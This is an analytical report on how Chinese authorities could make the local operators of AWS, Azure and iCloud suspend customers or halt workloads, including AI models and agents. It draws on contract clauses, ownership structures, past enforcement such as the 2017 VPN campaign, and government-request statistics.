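Either operator can normally end an agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Clause 5.2(b)(ii) lets it do so immediately in four situations:

- It has grounds to suspend the customer, and the problem cannot be fixed or has lasted 30 days since the suspension.
- Its relationship with a partner that supplies technology, equipment or buildings ends, or the partner requires it to change how it operates.
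- It needs to comply with the law or with requests from the authorities.
- The customer's agreement with the operator of the other Chinese region has ended.

The third item is the clearest contractual basis for a halt order because it does not depend on anything the customer has done. It is also harsher than suspension. Customers usually have 30 days after an agreement ends to retrieve their data, but the operators do not promise this when they terminate under clause 5.2(b), so a company that lost its account at an authority's request might immediately lose access to its files.

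Under the second item, Sinnet or NWCD could end its customers' contracts immediately if Amazon stopped supplying its technology or demanded changes to the way the service ran. The clause permits termination but does not require it, so an operator that could keep the servers running without Amazon would be free to try.

#### Withdrawing a product

An order against a class of workloads might require the operator to withdraw a product from everyone. Under clause 1.5, the operator must normally give customers 12 months' notice before removing an important function they use. It can act sooner to deal with an emergency, to comply with the law or a government request, or because it has lost the right to use third-party technology. It must then give as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

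#### What customers could do about it

Customers would have little chance of compensation. Sinnet's agreement excludes liability for failures caused by government orders and for service unavailability. Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to three arbitrators at the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission in Beijing. Sinnet is therefore unlikely to hesitate over an order for fear of customers' claims.

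### Removing content and programs

The service terms that Sinnet (2026) and Western Cloud Data (2026) updated on 15 June 2026 set out a more limited measure. An operator that reasonably believes a customer's content breaks the law or the contract notifies the customer, who has two business days to remove it or block access to it. After that, the operator may do so itself or, if it cannot, suspend the service.

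The operator may remove such content at once, without prior notice, to comply with a "judicial, regulatory or other governmental order or request". It must tell the customer promptly afterwards unless the law forbids this. This power is useful against a single website or file because the rest of the customer's work can continue.

The power to remove content without notice can also apply to programs, because Sinnet's customer agreement defines content to include software and machine images, the stored copies from which customers start virtual servers. An AI model and the program that runs it would probably count. But the operator can use this power only on content it believes breaks the law or the contract, so an order to stop lawful AI work would fit better under the termination clause.

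Under the customer agreements, if the customer or the operator finds illegal content, the customer must cut off access, keep records and report the violation to the authorities. The operator may also remove the content and suspend the customer immediately.

Several of the service terms would help an operator identify the workloads that an order covered:

- Customers must provide information about their content, including copies of their apps, when the operator reasonably asks for it to check that they are following the contract.
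- The monitoring service collects figures on processor use, data transfer and disk use. The operator or its licensors, which presumably include Amazon, may use them to maintain and provide the services.
- Customers that offer generative AI in China must complete the security assessments and official filings that the law requires.

The last item is particularly relevant to AI because an operator could ask a customer for proof that it had made the filings. A customer that had not made them would be breaking both the law and the terms, and Sinnet or NWCD could then suspend it without inspecting its model.

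The terms also allow either operator to terminate or replace the virtual servers customers rent because of failure, retirement or "other requirements made by us". Customers give up any right of physical access to the machines. The terms do not show whether the operators need Amazon's help to stop a server.

### The 2017 campaign against unapproved VPNs

In January 2017, the Chinese government banned virtual private networks (VPNs) that regulators had not approved. A VPN is an encrypted connection that can bypass the country's internet filters. Hundreds of businesses, media organisations and research institutions depended on VPNs to reach foreign websites. Enforcement tightened ahead of a Communist Party congress that autumn, and at the end of July Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese app store.

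Sinnet then emailed AWS customers asking them to delete tools for getting around the filters, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Cloud Customers Are Told* (1 August 2017). It cited requests from the public security ministry and MIIT. A Sinnet employee told Reuters that the company had asked clients to check for illegal cross-border business. The employee said that if Sinnet found clients using unapproved VPNs, "we will shut down services".

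Amazon presented this as Sinnet's responsibility. A spokeswoman said Sinnet had to ensure that its customers in China complied with local laws, and that its notice was meant to remind them of their obligations. A spokesman told Reuters that Amazon had to operate through local partners to comply with Chinese law. A person familiar with the matter told Fox Business that nothing had changed in how Amazon's services worked in China.

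The two ministries made the request, Sinnet contacted the customers and threatened to act, and Amazon left the matter to Sinnet. Part of this account comes from anonymous employees, and the relevant authority did not respond to Reuters. An AWS employee also said the directives had come from the government, but Reuters did not report whether Amazon itself had received any, so officials may have spoken to both companies.

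This was close to an order against a class of workloads. The authorities objected to a type of software, and Sinnet had to find out which customers used it. It first asked customers to check their own systems. That was probably enough for companies that did not want to lose their servers, but it would not have caught a customer determined to hide a VPN. Neither news report describes Sinnet shutting a customer down, so the case is good evidence of whom the authorities approached but weaker evidence of how Sinnet would carry out a halt.

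Amazon still owned the machines in Beijing that summer, and Sinnet did not buy them until November. The ministries went to Sinnet anyway, which suggests they cared more about who operated the service than who owned the equipment.

### AI chips and models in the two regions

The regions have supported AI work for years. When the Ningxia region launched, none of its server types had a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most large AI models run. By June 2019, both regions offered P3 servers with up to eight GPUs each. AWS (2019) promoted them for machine learning and that month cut the price of a one-year reservation by 40% in Beijing and 30% in Ningxia. SageMaker, Amazon's service for building, training and running machine-learning models, became available in both regions in April 2020.

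Customers can also rent G4 servers, which AWS offers with one or more GPUs. In April 2024, AWS added G5 servers, which use Nvidia's A10G GPU, and recommended them for training and running language and recommendation models (AWS, 2024). The A10G appears to be the newest GPU for AI that AWS has announced for both regions.

Some AI work needs no GPU. AWS's *Amazon EC2 C8g, M8g and R8g instances are now available* (2025) lists running trained models among the uses of new servers with Graviton4, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. An operator that looked only for servers with AI chips would miss AI workloads running on these servers.

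SageMaker does not support all of this hardware. According to *Amazon SageMaker AI*, AWS's guide to the Chinese version, the part of the service that runs finished models does not support G5 or Graviton servers. It also does not support the more powerful p4d servers or those with Inferentia, a chip Amazon designed for AI. To run a model on a G5 server, a customer would have to rent the server directly and set up the software.

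These chips are suitable for running AI models and training small or medium-sized ones. Training the largest models takes many thousands of much more powerful chips. Most of the AI work in Amazon's Chinese regions therefore probably comes from companies that use AI in their products and operations.

It is harder to establish which models are available. Outside China, AWS customers can get models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Services by Region* (2026) did not list Bedrock for China in February 2026. Beijing has JumpStart, a catalogue of ready-made models within SageMaker, but Ningxia does not. Sinnet's service terms state that the catalogue includes generative AI models from other companies. IT168 reported third-party models in November 2026 but did not name them. It added that local partners supply software that filters the models' inputs and outputs.

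Sinnet has tried to limit its responsibility for these models by requiring JumpStart customers to agree that it only provides access to the models and is not a "generative AI service provider" under Chinese regulations. The agreement makes customers responsible for official filings. But it does not bind the CAC, which could still decide that Sinnet is a provider, and it does not change Sinnet's duties as a cloud operator.

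### AI agents

On 29 September 2026, Amazon launched Bedrock AgentCore in both regions. It is a platform for AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with limited human help. AgentCore can run without the models in Amazon Bedrock. 智东西's *亚马逊云科技Amazon Bedrock AgentCore在中国区域上线* (2026) reported that it works with any model and with agents built in any software framework.

The platform had six functions at launch:

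- The runtime runs each agent session in its own isolated virtual machine.
- The gateway connects agents to other software and can limit how much each user does.
- The identity service controls who may use an agent and stores the passwords and keys that it needs.
- The browser lets agents read websites and fill in forms.
- The code interpreter lets them write and run programs in a closed environment.
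- The monitoring tools record each step an agent takes.

According to 智东西, AgentCore can scale from zero to hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sessions. Amazon was working with customers in cars, healthcare, software and retail, and suggested uses such as customer service, checking documents and controlling household devices. AWS's *Amazon Lambda MicroVMs Now Available in China Regions* advertises another way to give each agent task its own isolated machine.

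The operator could withdraw AgentCore or block the accounts that use it. But an AgentCore agent may rely on a model that runs elsewhere, and stopping the agent would leave that model available for other work.

Sessions can last up to eight hours, so if Sinnet or NWCD only blocked new sessions, agents already running might continue for the rest of the working day. To stop them immediately, the operator would also have to end existing sessions.

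## Microsoft Azure: 21Vianet

Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, which does business as 21Vianet, operates all of Azure's mainland regions, so officials who wanted to halt Azure would deal with a single operator. Its ultimate parent is a foreign company listed on Nasdaq, but Blue Cloud and the data centres it runs are Chinese. Microsoft already warns customers that 21Vianet will act against websites that lack a police registration and may suspend access to them.

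### From Shanghai Blue Cloud to Nasdaq

The name "21Vianet" can refer to several companies. In Microsoft's documents it means Shanghai Blue Cloud, a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center. Both are part of VNET Group, a data centre business that was called 21Vianet Group when it signed its first Azure agreement with Microsoft in 2012. An order addressed only to "21Vianet" could be ambiguous, but an official could identify the right company from a customer's contract.

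VNET is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so it is a foreign investor under the licence rule and cannot simply own a Chinese company with an IDC licence. It has used variable interest entities, companies it controls through contracts instead of shares. 21Vianet's *20F 2020FY*, the group's annual report for 2020, names several of them, including Beijing Yiyun Network Technology, which it calls "21Vianet Technology". In another annual report, 21Vianet said that it had no equity in four such companies but included their results in its accounts.

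Neither Blue Cloud nor its parent, Beijing 21Vianet Broadband, is among the four, but one of the four may own the parent. VNET would then control Blue Cloud through a Chinese company that it controls by contract, which would explain how a group with a foreign parent can run a licensed cloud. This structure is inferred from the licence rule, and the group may have reorganised since 2020.

It is also unclear which company holds the licence. In a 2012 analysis for the research firm Forrester, *Microsoft Public Cloud Services Land In Mainland China*, Xia wrote that 21Vianet Group had a value-added telecom licence. The group is a Cayman company and could hardly have held one itself, so one of its Chinese companies presumably did. Blue Cloud is the most likely holder today because it runs the service and signs the contracts, but it might rely on a licence in its parent's name. If it does, MIIT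 would have to threaten to revoke the parent's licence, while the police could still tell Blue Cloud to suspend a customer.

### Who controls VNET in 2026

In May 2026, VNET (2026) announced that two new investors, PJ Millennium I and PJ Millennium II, would buy up to 650 million of its shares from subsidiaries of Hong Kong-listed Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings. The sale closed in September. *世纪互联宣布宁德时代关联方战略投资完成交割* (赵, 2026) puts the price at about $942 million and the buyers' current stake at about 38.1% of VNET.

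News reports link the buyers to CATL, a large Chinese battery maker. The buyers belong to a partnership whose general partner, the firm that manages it, is an affiliate of CATL. VNET describes that affiliate as "non-controlled and non-consolidated", meaning that CATL neither controls it nor includes it in its own accounts. However, Telecompaper's *Vnet adds CATL executive to board of directors* reports that in November 2026 VNET appointed to its board a CATL executive, Fuqiang Wang, whom the two buyers had nominated.

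Josh Sheng Chen, VNET's founder, still has more votes than the new investors. He was its executive chairperson and interim chief executive when the group announced the sale. The percentages below are calculated from share counts in VNET's *Schedule 13D* (2026), a disclosure Chen filed in May, on the assumption that the buyers took all the shares on offer.

| Holder | Share of VNET | Share of votes |
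|---|---|---|
| Chen's own companies | 5.8% | 17.9% |
| PJ Millennium, shares whose votes Chen can direct | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| PJ Millennium, other shares | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| All other shareholders | 56.2% | 49.3% |

Chen's companies hold about 28.5 million of the 30.7 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He can also instruct the buyers how to vote half their shares on certain matters for a limited period. Together, these shares and instructions give him about 34% of the votes. Before the sale he had about 41%, because he could direct a larger block that belonged to one of the sellers. His companies also own all the Class C shares, and VNET needs the consent of Class C holders for some corporate decisions. 赵 reported that Chen remains in actual control, which is plausible even though he lacks a majority.

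Chen would probably matter more than CATL in carrying out a halt order. CATL is a shareholder and does not run the servers, while Chen, as head of the group, could tell Blue Cloud's managers to comply quickly or to seek a compromise. He is a Chinese citizen whose business depends on Chinese licences. VNET has more than 7,000 corporate customers for its hosting and related services, including government bodies, and operates in more than 30 cities, so it would risk much more than its Azure business by defying the authorities over one Azure customer.

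The new investors have no obvious reason to resist either. They plan to work with VNET on energy storage, power supply and equipment for AI data centres, according to 赵. In August the two sides announced plans for gigawatt-scale computing sites, and projects of that size would need the government's goodwill.

### What the foreign parent changes

Azure in China is subject to Chinese law even though its operator, Blue Cloud, has a Cayman parent, VNET. Blue Cloud is a Chinese company, and officials could give it an order without involving VNET's board or shareholders. If VNET told Blue Cloud to disobey, and if VNET does control it through contracts, VNET might have to try to enforce those contracts in China against a company that was obeying the government, and would be unlikely to succeed.

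The Nasdaq listing might make a very large halt harder to conceal. VNET files audited accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and announced in April that it had filed its report for 2025 (VNET, 2026). If the authorities shut down all of Azure in China, VNET would probably have to tell its investors. The suspension of one customer would be too small to appear in its filings.

21Vianet's ownership also shows that a "local" operator can have many foreign investors. The licence rule keeps them from owning shares in the licence holder, but they can own shares in an offshore company that controls it. Sinnet, Amazon's partner in Beijing, differs because it is listed in Shenzhen. That difference would matter little to an official delivering an order.

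### How Microsoft and 21Vianet divide the work

The partnership had official support from the start. On 1 November 2012, Microsoft, the 21Vianet group and the Shanghai city government announced that they had signed an agreement to bring Azure and Office 365 to China. A deputy mayor who also sat on the standing committee of the city's Communist Party attended the ceremony, according to 21Vianet (2012). Xia described Microsoft as the first multinational to offer public cloud services on the mainland from infrastructure inside the country.

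The companies have renewed their arrangement at least twice. In April 2015, 21Vianet announced that it had extended its "commercial operator agreement" with Microsoft by four years, to the end of 2018, and would continue to "fully operate" both services (21Vianet, 2015). When the companies extended their partnership again, Microsoft said it contributed the technology and 21Vianet contributed expertise in local operations. Microsoft also reported that the services had grown at triple-digit rates for nearly four years.

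Microsoft still describes Blue Cloud as independently operating and selling Azure in China, so the two companies presumably have an agreement in force. Past agreements ran for fixed periods, so Microsoft could perhaps leave by letting the current one expire. It is unclear whether it could withdraw its technology sooner.

USCC's *Red Cloud Rising* (2013), a report on Chinese cloud computing for a commission that advises the US Congress, originally described parts of Microsoft's partnership with 21Vianet inaccurately. The commission published a corrected version in March 2014 after Microsoft supplied new information. Much of what is known about the division of work therefore comes from the two companies. Both have reasons to stress 21Vianet's independence, since Microsoft needs to show that it is not running a cloud without a licence and 21Vianet that it is doing the work its licence covers.

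If their account is right, an order about an Azure customer should go to 21Vianet, since Microsoft neither sells nor runs the service. Officials could still contact Microsoft, which has staff and offices in China, to get technical advice or apply political pressure. Microsoft would then have grounds to refer them to 21Vianet.

### The separate Chinese Azure

Azure in China is a physically separate copy of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft lists different internet addresses for signing in, for the portal where customers manage their services and for the software interfaces that create and delete servers, so a customer's administrator has to connect to the Chinese system specifically. AWS's Chinese regions are separated in a similar way. A halt in China could therefore leave a customer's Azure servers elsewhere untouched.

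Customers can manage their Chinese workloads from anywhere, so a multinational's head office could stop a program from abroad if the authorities asked it to. Each subscription can have up to 199 co-administrators besides the main one, so blocking one employee's login would achieve little. To halt the workloads, 21Vianet would have to suspend the subscription or stop the servers.

The Chinese service includes Azure Machine Learning, which companies use to build and run models, and ready-made AI services such as speech recognition. Some features of the global version are missing or work differently. If ordered to stop AI workloads, 21Vianet could start with these products, because it could probably block every customer's access to them at once. As with AWS, it would have more trouble finding customers who had installed their own models on ordinary rented servers.

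#### Machines and engineers

It is less clear who owns Azure's servers. VNET rents space to customers who bring their own servers, so it can run a data centre without owning the equipment inside. Azure's servers could belong to Blue Cloud, another VNET company or a third party. Amazon cited Chinese law when it sold its Beijing equipment to Sinnet, which suggests that Microsoft would also have had difficulty owning such equipment. Microsoft is not known to have made a similar sale, perhaps because it never owned the servers.

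Ownership of the servers might matter little in a halt, as the 2017 VPN campaign suggested for AWS. If 21Vianet's staff control the buildings and the administrative accounts, they could stop a server regardless of who owns it.

Microsoft wrote the software, so its engineers presumably have to help with some faults. They could advise 21Vianet's staff, who would make the changes, or 21Vianet could give them temporary access. If 21Vianet "fully" operates the service, it should decide when to let them in and what they may access. The separate logins for customers do not prove that 21Vianet has this control, because Microsoft's engineers might have other ways into the system.

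Suspending an ordinary customer should not require their help, since 21Vianet must already be able to cut off customers who do not pay.

### The customer contract

Large customers sign an Online Service Premium Agreement with 21Vianet even if they buy through a reseller, so an authority would not need to find the reseller before acting against these customers. Microsoft says that online service providers in China must verify their users' real names and that business customers must supply a state-registered business licence.

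Microsoft's compliance guidance describes 21Vianet's power to suspend access to unregistered websites "according to applicable laws, regulations and the requirements of the public security authority". This power is narrower than that of Amazon's operators, which reserve the right to end a contract immediately if the authorities request it.

Under that guidance, customers also remain responsible for their own legal obligations. For example, they may use a VPN or private line for their own office or business purposes only if they buy it from a licensed supplier. Sinnet gave AWS customers a similar message in 2017.

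### How 21Vianet deals with unregistered websites

Website registration is the best example of how 21Vianet enforces government rules day to day. A company that wants to run a website on Azure in China must deal with two authorities.

It first files a record with MIIT, the telecom ministry. Microsoft tells customers that a domain name without this record is not allowed to go online. The domain name must also lead to an internet address included in the filing. Officials can use these records to trace a website to its address and, through the address, to the cloud that hosts it. They could then work out that an order about the website should go to 21Vianet.

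The company then has 30 days from the website's launch to register with the police where it operates. An individual registers with the police where they live. A Ministry of Public Security regulation on the security of internet connections requires this registration. If the owner misses the deadline, Microsoft warns that "21Vianet Blue Cloud" will take measures "including but not limited to suspension of access services".

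Suppose a retailer opens an online shop on Azure and files with MIIT but forgets to register with the police. After 30 days, 21Vianet may block access to the shop. The police set the requirement and 21Vianet enforces it, while Microsoft's only role is to tell customers about it. 21Vianet would need to know only that the registration was missing and would not have to inspect the contents of the shop's servers.

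The example is a limited model for a halt order. "Access services" most naturally means the website's connection to the internet. Cutting that connection would stop visitors from opening the shop, but the shop's servers might keep running. A company training an AI model on Azure may have no public website, in which case this rule would not affect its work. To stop the training, 21Vianet would have to shut down the servers or suspend the subscription.

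The rule also applies automatically to everyone who misses a known deadline, and the website's owner can fix the problem by registering. An official who wanted to stop a lawful AI workload would need another legal basis and would have to tell 21Vianet which customer to act against. Microsoft's guidance describes what 21Vianet will do but gives no examples or figures, so it is unclear how often 21Vianet suspends websites or how quickly.

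Disconnecting some customers would do much more harm than disconnecting a shop. Chinese law treats certain systems in energy, transport, finance and other sectors as critical information infrastructure because their failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public. Microsoft recommends that operators of these systems keep important data in China and says that 21Vianet's cloud can help them do so. If some of them use that cloud, halting all of Azure could damage services that the government wants to protect.

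### Microsoft's position in 2026

Microsoft has been reducing its presence in China while keeping Azure there. The fullest account is a Reuters report from August 2026, carried by AsiaOne as *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026). It cites corporate filings showing that at least 15 Microsoft branch offices and joint ventures had closed in five years, and five company sources who described a strategy of retreat.

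According to one source, Microsoft considered leaving China in 2023 because some executives thought the country brought too much geopolitical risk for too little return. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company remained committed to the Chinese market.

Reuters attributed the retreat to pressure from both governments. China has promoted domestic software since 2017, and Microsoft said the government had not recognised any foreign operating system as compliant with its "safe and reliable" purchasing policy. Reuters examined six government guides to buying computer systems, published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed a special Chinese edition of Windows 10 subject to extra requirements. US export controls on advanced technology have also made it harder for Microsoft to expand its AI and cloud businesses in China.

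These guides concern government computers and do not show how much officials use Azure. If government bodies also avoid Azure, halting it would disrupt the state less than halting a large Chinese cloud. Foreign multinationals and other private customers would then bear most of the harm.

In 2024 Microsoft also offered 1,000 leading engineers in China the chance to relocate to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and about a third accepted, according to Stanciuc. It is not known whether any of them worked on Azure's Chinese service. Their departure would matter to 21Vianet only if it relied on Microsoft staff in China for help with difficult faults.

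Microsoft has reasons to avoid a public fight over an order to 21Vianet. Two of Reuters' sources said the company wanted to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Alain Crozier, who ran its Chinese business until 2021, said Microsoft had one of the deepest relationships with the government of any technology company and had "never had a crisis". Microsoft has complied with censorship rules that Google refused to accept. Its record suggests it would try to settle a disagreement privately.

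### The Azure regions that 21Vianet does not run

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft stayed in China largely because it had built a profitable business with Chinese companies that need Western technology for their operations abroad. ByteDance is one such company. This business is separate from 21Vianet's, because 21Vianet operates only the Chinese copy of Azure. It is unclear whether the 1.5% of revenue that Microsoft attributed to China includes what these companies spend on Azure outside China.

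ByteDance reportedly plans to spend about $500 million more on Azure, on top of an already large contract. OpenAI bars most Chinese companies from using its models, but Microsoft has the right to sell them through Azure and does not apply the same restrictions, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*. The article does not identify the regions ByteDance would use, and 21Vianet would have no part in any work outside mainland China.

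A large order from a Chinese company therefore does not show that 21Vianet is running a large AI workload. Chinese officials could still pressure Microsoft by discouraging companies such as ByteDance from buying its services abroad. That might cost Microsoft more than losing its income from the Chinese regions, but it would not stop any of the servers that 21Vianet operates.

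## Apple iCloud: Guizhou-Cloud Big Data

GCBD can suspend any mainland iCloud user at a government agency's request, and Apple can separately suspend the account the user signs in with. Apple therefore has a more direct role in iCloud than Amazon and Microsoft have in their Chinese clouds. Most public debate about iCloud in China has been about encryption keys, which determine who can read users' data but aren't needed to switch the service off.

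### What an order could stop

iCloud turns on automatically when someone signs in to a new iPhone. Because its customers store data and do not rent servers, a halt order would mean suspending accounts, withdrawing functions or closing the whole service.

If GCBD suspended one person's iCloud account, their phone would still work and keep the files already on it. But it would stop backing up to iCloud, and the user could lose access to iCloud mail and anything stored only online. Some third-party apps might also stop working properly, because they store users' data in iCloud.

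Officials could instead order GCBD to disable a feature for all users. File sharing is a plausible target because users can publish files through links that anyone can open. GCBD could perhaps disable those links without affecting private backups.

Closing all of iCloud would inconvenience many people but would probably do less economic damage than halting Azure or an AWS region, because businesses do not run their websites and databases on iCloud.

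### GCBD and the companies around it

According to Dou (2018), in *Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Takes Over iCloud in China's Mainland*, Guizhou's provincial government formed GCBD, which became responsible for the legal and financial affairs of mainland iCloud users on 28 February 2018. Ma and Yang (2018) reported that the province also owned the company. Neither Sinnet, which is listed in Shenzhen, nor 21Vianet, which has an offshore parent, is owned by a provincial government. Guizhou officials could use the province's ownership, as well as the law, to pressure GCBD.

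Apple's Chinese-language list of responsible companies names AIPO Cloud (云上艾珀), which signs the contract with users, as the mainland operator. GCBD's Chinese name, 云上贵州, begins with the same two characters, so AIPO Cloud is probably part of the GCBD group.

Apple's own company in the province, Apple Technology Services (Guizhou), may help GCBD provide iCloud. Other Apple companies may help too, including Apple Inc. in California. When they do, Apple's iCloud terms give them "a legal position equivalent to an additional party" to the contract. AWS customers in China, by contrast, have no contract with Amazon for the service.

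The current terms do not name the owner of any third-party servers, so China Telecom may still supply storage, as it did in 2018, or another company may have replaced it.

#### The investigation of GCBD's chairman

In September 2025, the Guizhou government announced that it was investigating Xu Hao, chairman of the GCBD group, for alleged "serious violations of discipline and law", Liu reported. Chinese authorities often use this phrase in corruption cases. Xu had last appeared in public in late August at a data industry fair, where the group signed a cooperation agreement with the security company 360.

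No public evidence indicates that the case concerned iCloud, and its outcome is unclear. GCBD was still the operator a year later. But open resistance to an order from Guizhou officials is unlikely, because a GCBD manager who refused would be defying a government that owns the company and can investigate its executives.

### What the iCloud terms allow

The current terms date from 14 September 2026. They distinguish iCloud, which GCBD provides, from the Apple Account, which Apple provides. Users need the account to sign in to iCloud and also use it for other Apple products.

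#### Suspension and termination

Under section VII.B, GCBD may immediately suspend or end all or part of a user's access to iCloud without prior notice, and Apple may do the same to the user's account. The listed causes include requests and orders from the police, courts and other government agencies, the service becoming unlawful, illegal activity by the user, and unexpected security problems.

The clause is broader than the suspension clause in the AWS contracts, which does not mention government orders. GCBD would not have to find that the user had done anything wrong. It could also withdraw only part of the service.

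If the police asked GCBD to stop a user from sharing files, GCBD could restrict that function or suspend the user's iCloud access entirely. Either way, the user could still sign in to Apple's other services. If Apple suspended the account instead, the user would probably lose those services as well as iCloud. An official who wanted to stop only iCloud would therefore have good reason to go to GCBD.

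A user whose account is terminated may lose the storage and email address that go with it, and the companies will delete the data "after a period of time" that the terms do not specify. Suspension is therefore much easier to reverse than termination.

As in the AWS contracts, the terms exclude liability for such action and send disputes to arbitration in Beijing, so fear of customers' claims is unlikely to delay compliance.

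#### Access to data and removal of content

Section V.E allows GCBD to access, use, preserve and disclose a user's content if the law requires it or if GCBD believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to comply with a "legal process or request". GCBD may also screen content, and may remove it without prior notice if it breaks the law or the terms, or is "objectionable".

The wording on data access has changed since the handover. In 2018, Global Voices quoted a new paragraph in the terms that gave both "Apple and GCBD" the right to access stored data. That sentence now mentions only GCBD. The change may make little practical difference, because elsewhere in the terms, references to GCBD include Apple wherever Apple provides support.

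#### Moving an account abroad

Users can change the country of their Apple Account, which moves their iCloud data from GCBD to Apple. GCBD deletes its copy once the move is complete. A user who feared suspension might leave this way, but restrictions may apply under the terms. If GCBD had already blocked the account, the user might have to regain access before moving any data.

### Who holds the encryption keys

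Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Apple's standard design keeps the keys for much of iCloud's data in data centres so that the company can help people who forget their passwords. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices can unlock the data.

Apple's general security guide for iCloud lists saved passwords and health data among the categories that are end-to-end encrypted by default. Backups, photos, notes and files are end-to-end encrypted only if the user turns on Advanced Data Protection, an option the GCBD terms offer to mainland users. Mail, contacts and calendars are not end-to-end encrypted even with that option on.

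The terms warn that nobody can recover this data for a user who loses every means of access. If GCBD received a demand for a user's photos and that user had turned on the option, GCBD could hand over the stored files but should not be able to make them readable.

#### The dispute over control

Press accounts often confuse where the keys are with who controls them. On the day of the handover, MacRumors (2018) reported that GCBD's servers would host Chinese users' accounts and the keys needed to unlock them, which describes only where the keys are stored. Apple told Reuters the same month that it alone would control the keys, though it would now store them in China.

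Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had raised the question that January in a blog post, *Apple in China: Who holds the keys?*. Apple had announced that GCBD would run the service, but Green could not tell from the announcement which company would control the keys. If GCBD could use them, it could read any data without end-to-end encryption, regardless of Apple's policy.

In May 2021, The New York Times reported, based on internal Apple documents and interviews, that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, while Apple's staff would largely monitor them from abroad. Apple had stored the keys in the same data centres as the data. The Chinese government would not allow the key-storage equipment Apple used elsewhere, so Apple had designed its own replacement.

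Security experts told the newspaper that these concessions would make it nearly impossible for Apple to keep the government out. The documents did not show that officials had gained access. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data in China, and that it still controlled the keys.

The two accounts can both be true. Apple may decide when its systems use a key, while GCBD's employees have physical access to the machine that holds it. The protection Apple's control provides would then depend on how well that machine resists someone with such access and plenty of time. Outsiders have no public way to test that resistance.

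### Switching off without reading

Most of this dispute is irrelevant to a halt order, because GCBD can withhold a user's files without decrypting them. Advanced Data Protection would keep the files' contents private but wouldn't prevent GCBD from stopping the service.

The 2018 handover included a planned shutdown of this kind. Apple had seven weeks to notify every mainland user. According to TechNode (2018), any account whose owner had not received the notice by 28 February would stay disabled and not move to GCBD. The data would remain in iCloud, and the user could reactivate the account by accepting the new terms.

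According to the Times, state employees physically control the servers. That control matters more for a halt than for reading data, because someone who can enter the building can disconnect the servers without any key or password. Disconnecting a server would be a crude measure, since it may hold many people's data. To suspend a single user, GCBD would need working account-management tools, which Apple presumably designed.

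### What Apple reports about government requests

Apple publishes counts of the government requests it receives. The figures below are from Apple's transparency report for July to December 2025 and cover mainland China.

| What officials asked about | Requests | Devices, payment identifiers or accounts named | Requests in which Apple provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, often lost or stolen | 1,260 | 422,030 | 1,189 (94%) |
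| Payment cards and similar identifiers | 109 | 2,131 | 90 (83%) |
| Accounts | 441 | 2,461 | 388 (88%) |

Apple challenged or rejected three of the 441 account requests. In 293 it provided content, such as photos, email or backups, and in another 95 it provided only details such as names or connection records. Only the United States and Brazil obtained content in more cases. German authorities made 3,121 account requests and obtained content in two of them.

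A likely reason for the difference is that foreign requests for content must comply with American privacy law where it applies. The Times reported that Apple believed GCBD's role shielded it from that law, because Chinese authorities would ask GCBD for the data. It also reported that Apple disclosed content to the Chinese government in nine cases in the three years after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. The 293 cases in half a year are a very large increase from that, though changes in counting may explain some of it.

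Apple does not say in its report whether it counts requests that officials send to GCBD. If it does, the table covers at least some of the requests GCBD handles. If it doesn't, Chinese officials obtained content hundreds of times by asking Apple directly, and GCBD may have received many more requests.

The report also counts requests to restrict or delete an account, which are the closest equivalent to a halt order against one person. Apple received 246 worldwide and restricted accounts in 215 of them. The report lists only countries that made such requests, and mainland China is not among them. Chinese authorities may have made none, or they may have sent requests to GCBD that Apple did not count. Apple normally requires a court order showing unlawful use before it restricts an account. The GCBD terms mention no such requirement, so a request to GCBD would probably be easier to make.

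### The App Store, which Apple runs itself

The App Store is a useful comparison because Apple runs it without a Chinese operator such as GCBD. In July 2017, Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store and told developers that the apps contained content illegal in China. It said publicly that MIIT required VPN providers to be licensed and that Apple had to remove apps that did not comply. It later told two American senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps in 2017.

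That same summer, Sinnet wrote to AWS customers about VPNs, and Amazon said compliance was Sinnet's responsibility. Apple had no local operator to refer officials to, so it carried out the removals and answered the criticism itself.

Apple has continued to comply with China's requests, removing 1,307 apps in 2024, compared with 171 for Russia, the next highest, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. Removing an app from the store prevents new downloads but does not necessarily stop copies already on people's phones from working.

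These removals suggest that Apple would not try to obstruct an order to GCBD on principle. MacRumors reported that Apple had opposed the rules that led to the iCloud handover but complied when it failed to change them.

### Who runs Apple's AI features

Apple is introducing Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in China under a different arrangement, in which GCBD has no confirmed role. Apple opened some features to Chinese developers on 4 November 2026, and Alibaba expects a general release in December.

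Many of the features run on the phone itself. In July, the CAC published a list of seven phone AI services that had completed registration, including those of Apple, Samsung and Huawei. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) described this as the regulator's first approval of AI designed for smartphones. Apple's service is registered to Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* (王智远, 2026). If the CAC wanted to stop these features, it would therefore probably order Apple to do so.

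MIIT gave Apple network access permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

#### Requests that go to Alibaba

Siri can pass some requests to Qwen. Users can also ask Qwen about photos, PDFs and presentations or have it write text, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) reported that users decide whether to turn Qwen on and what to share with it, and that Alibaba has promised not to train its models on their requests or the answers.

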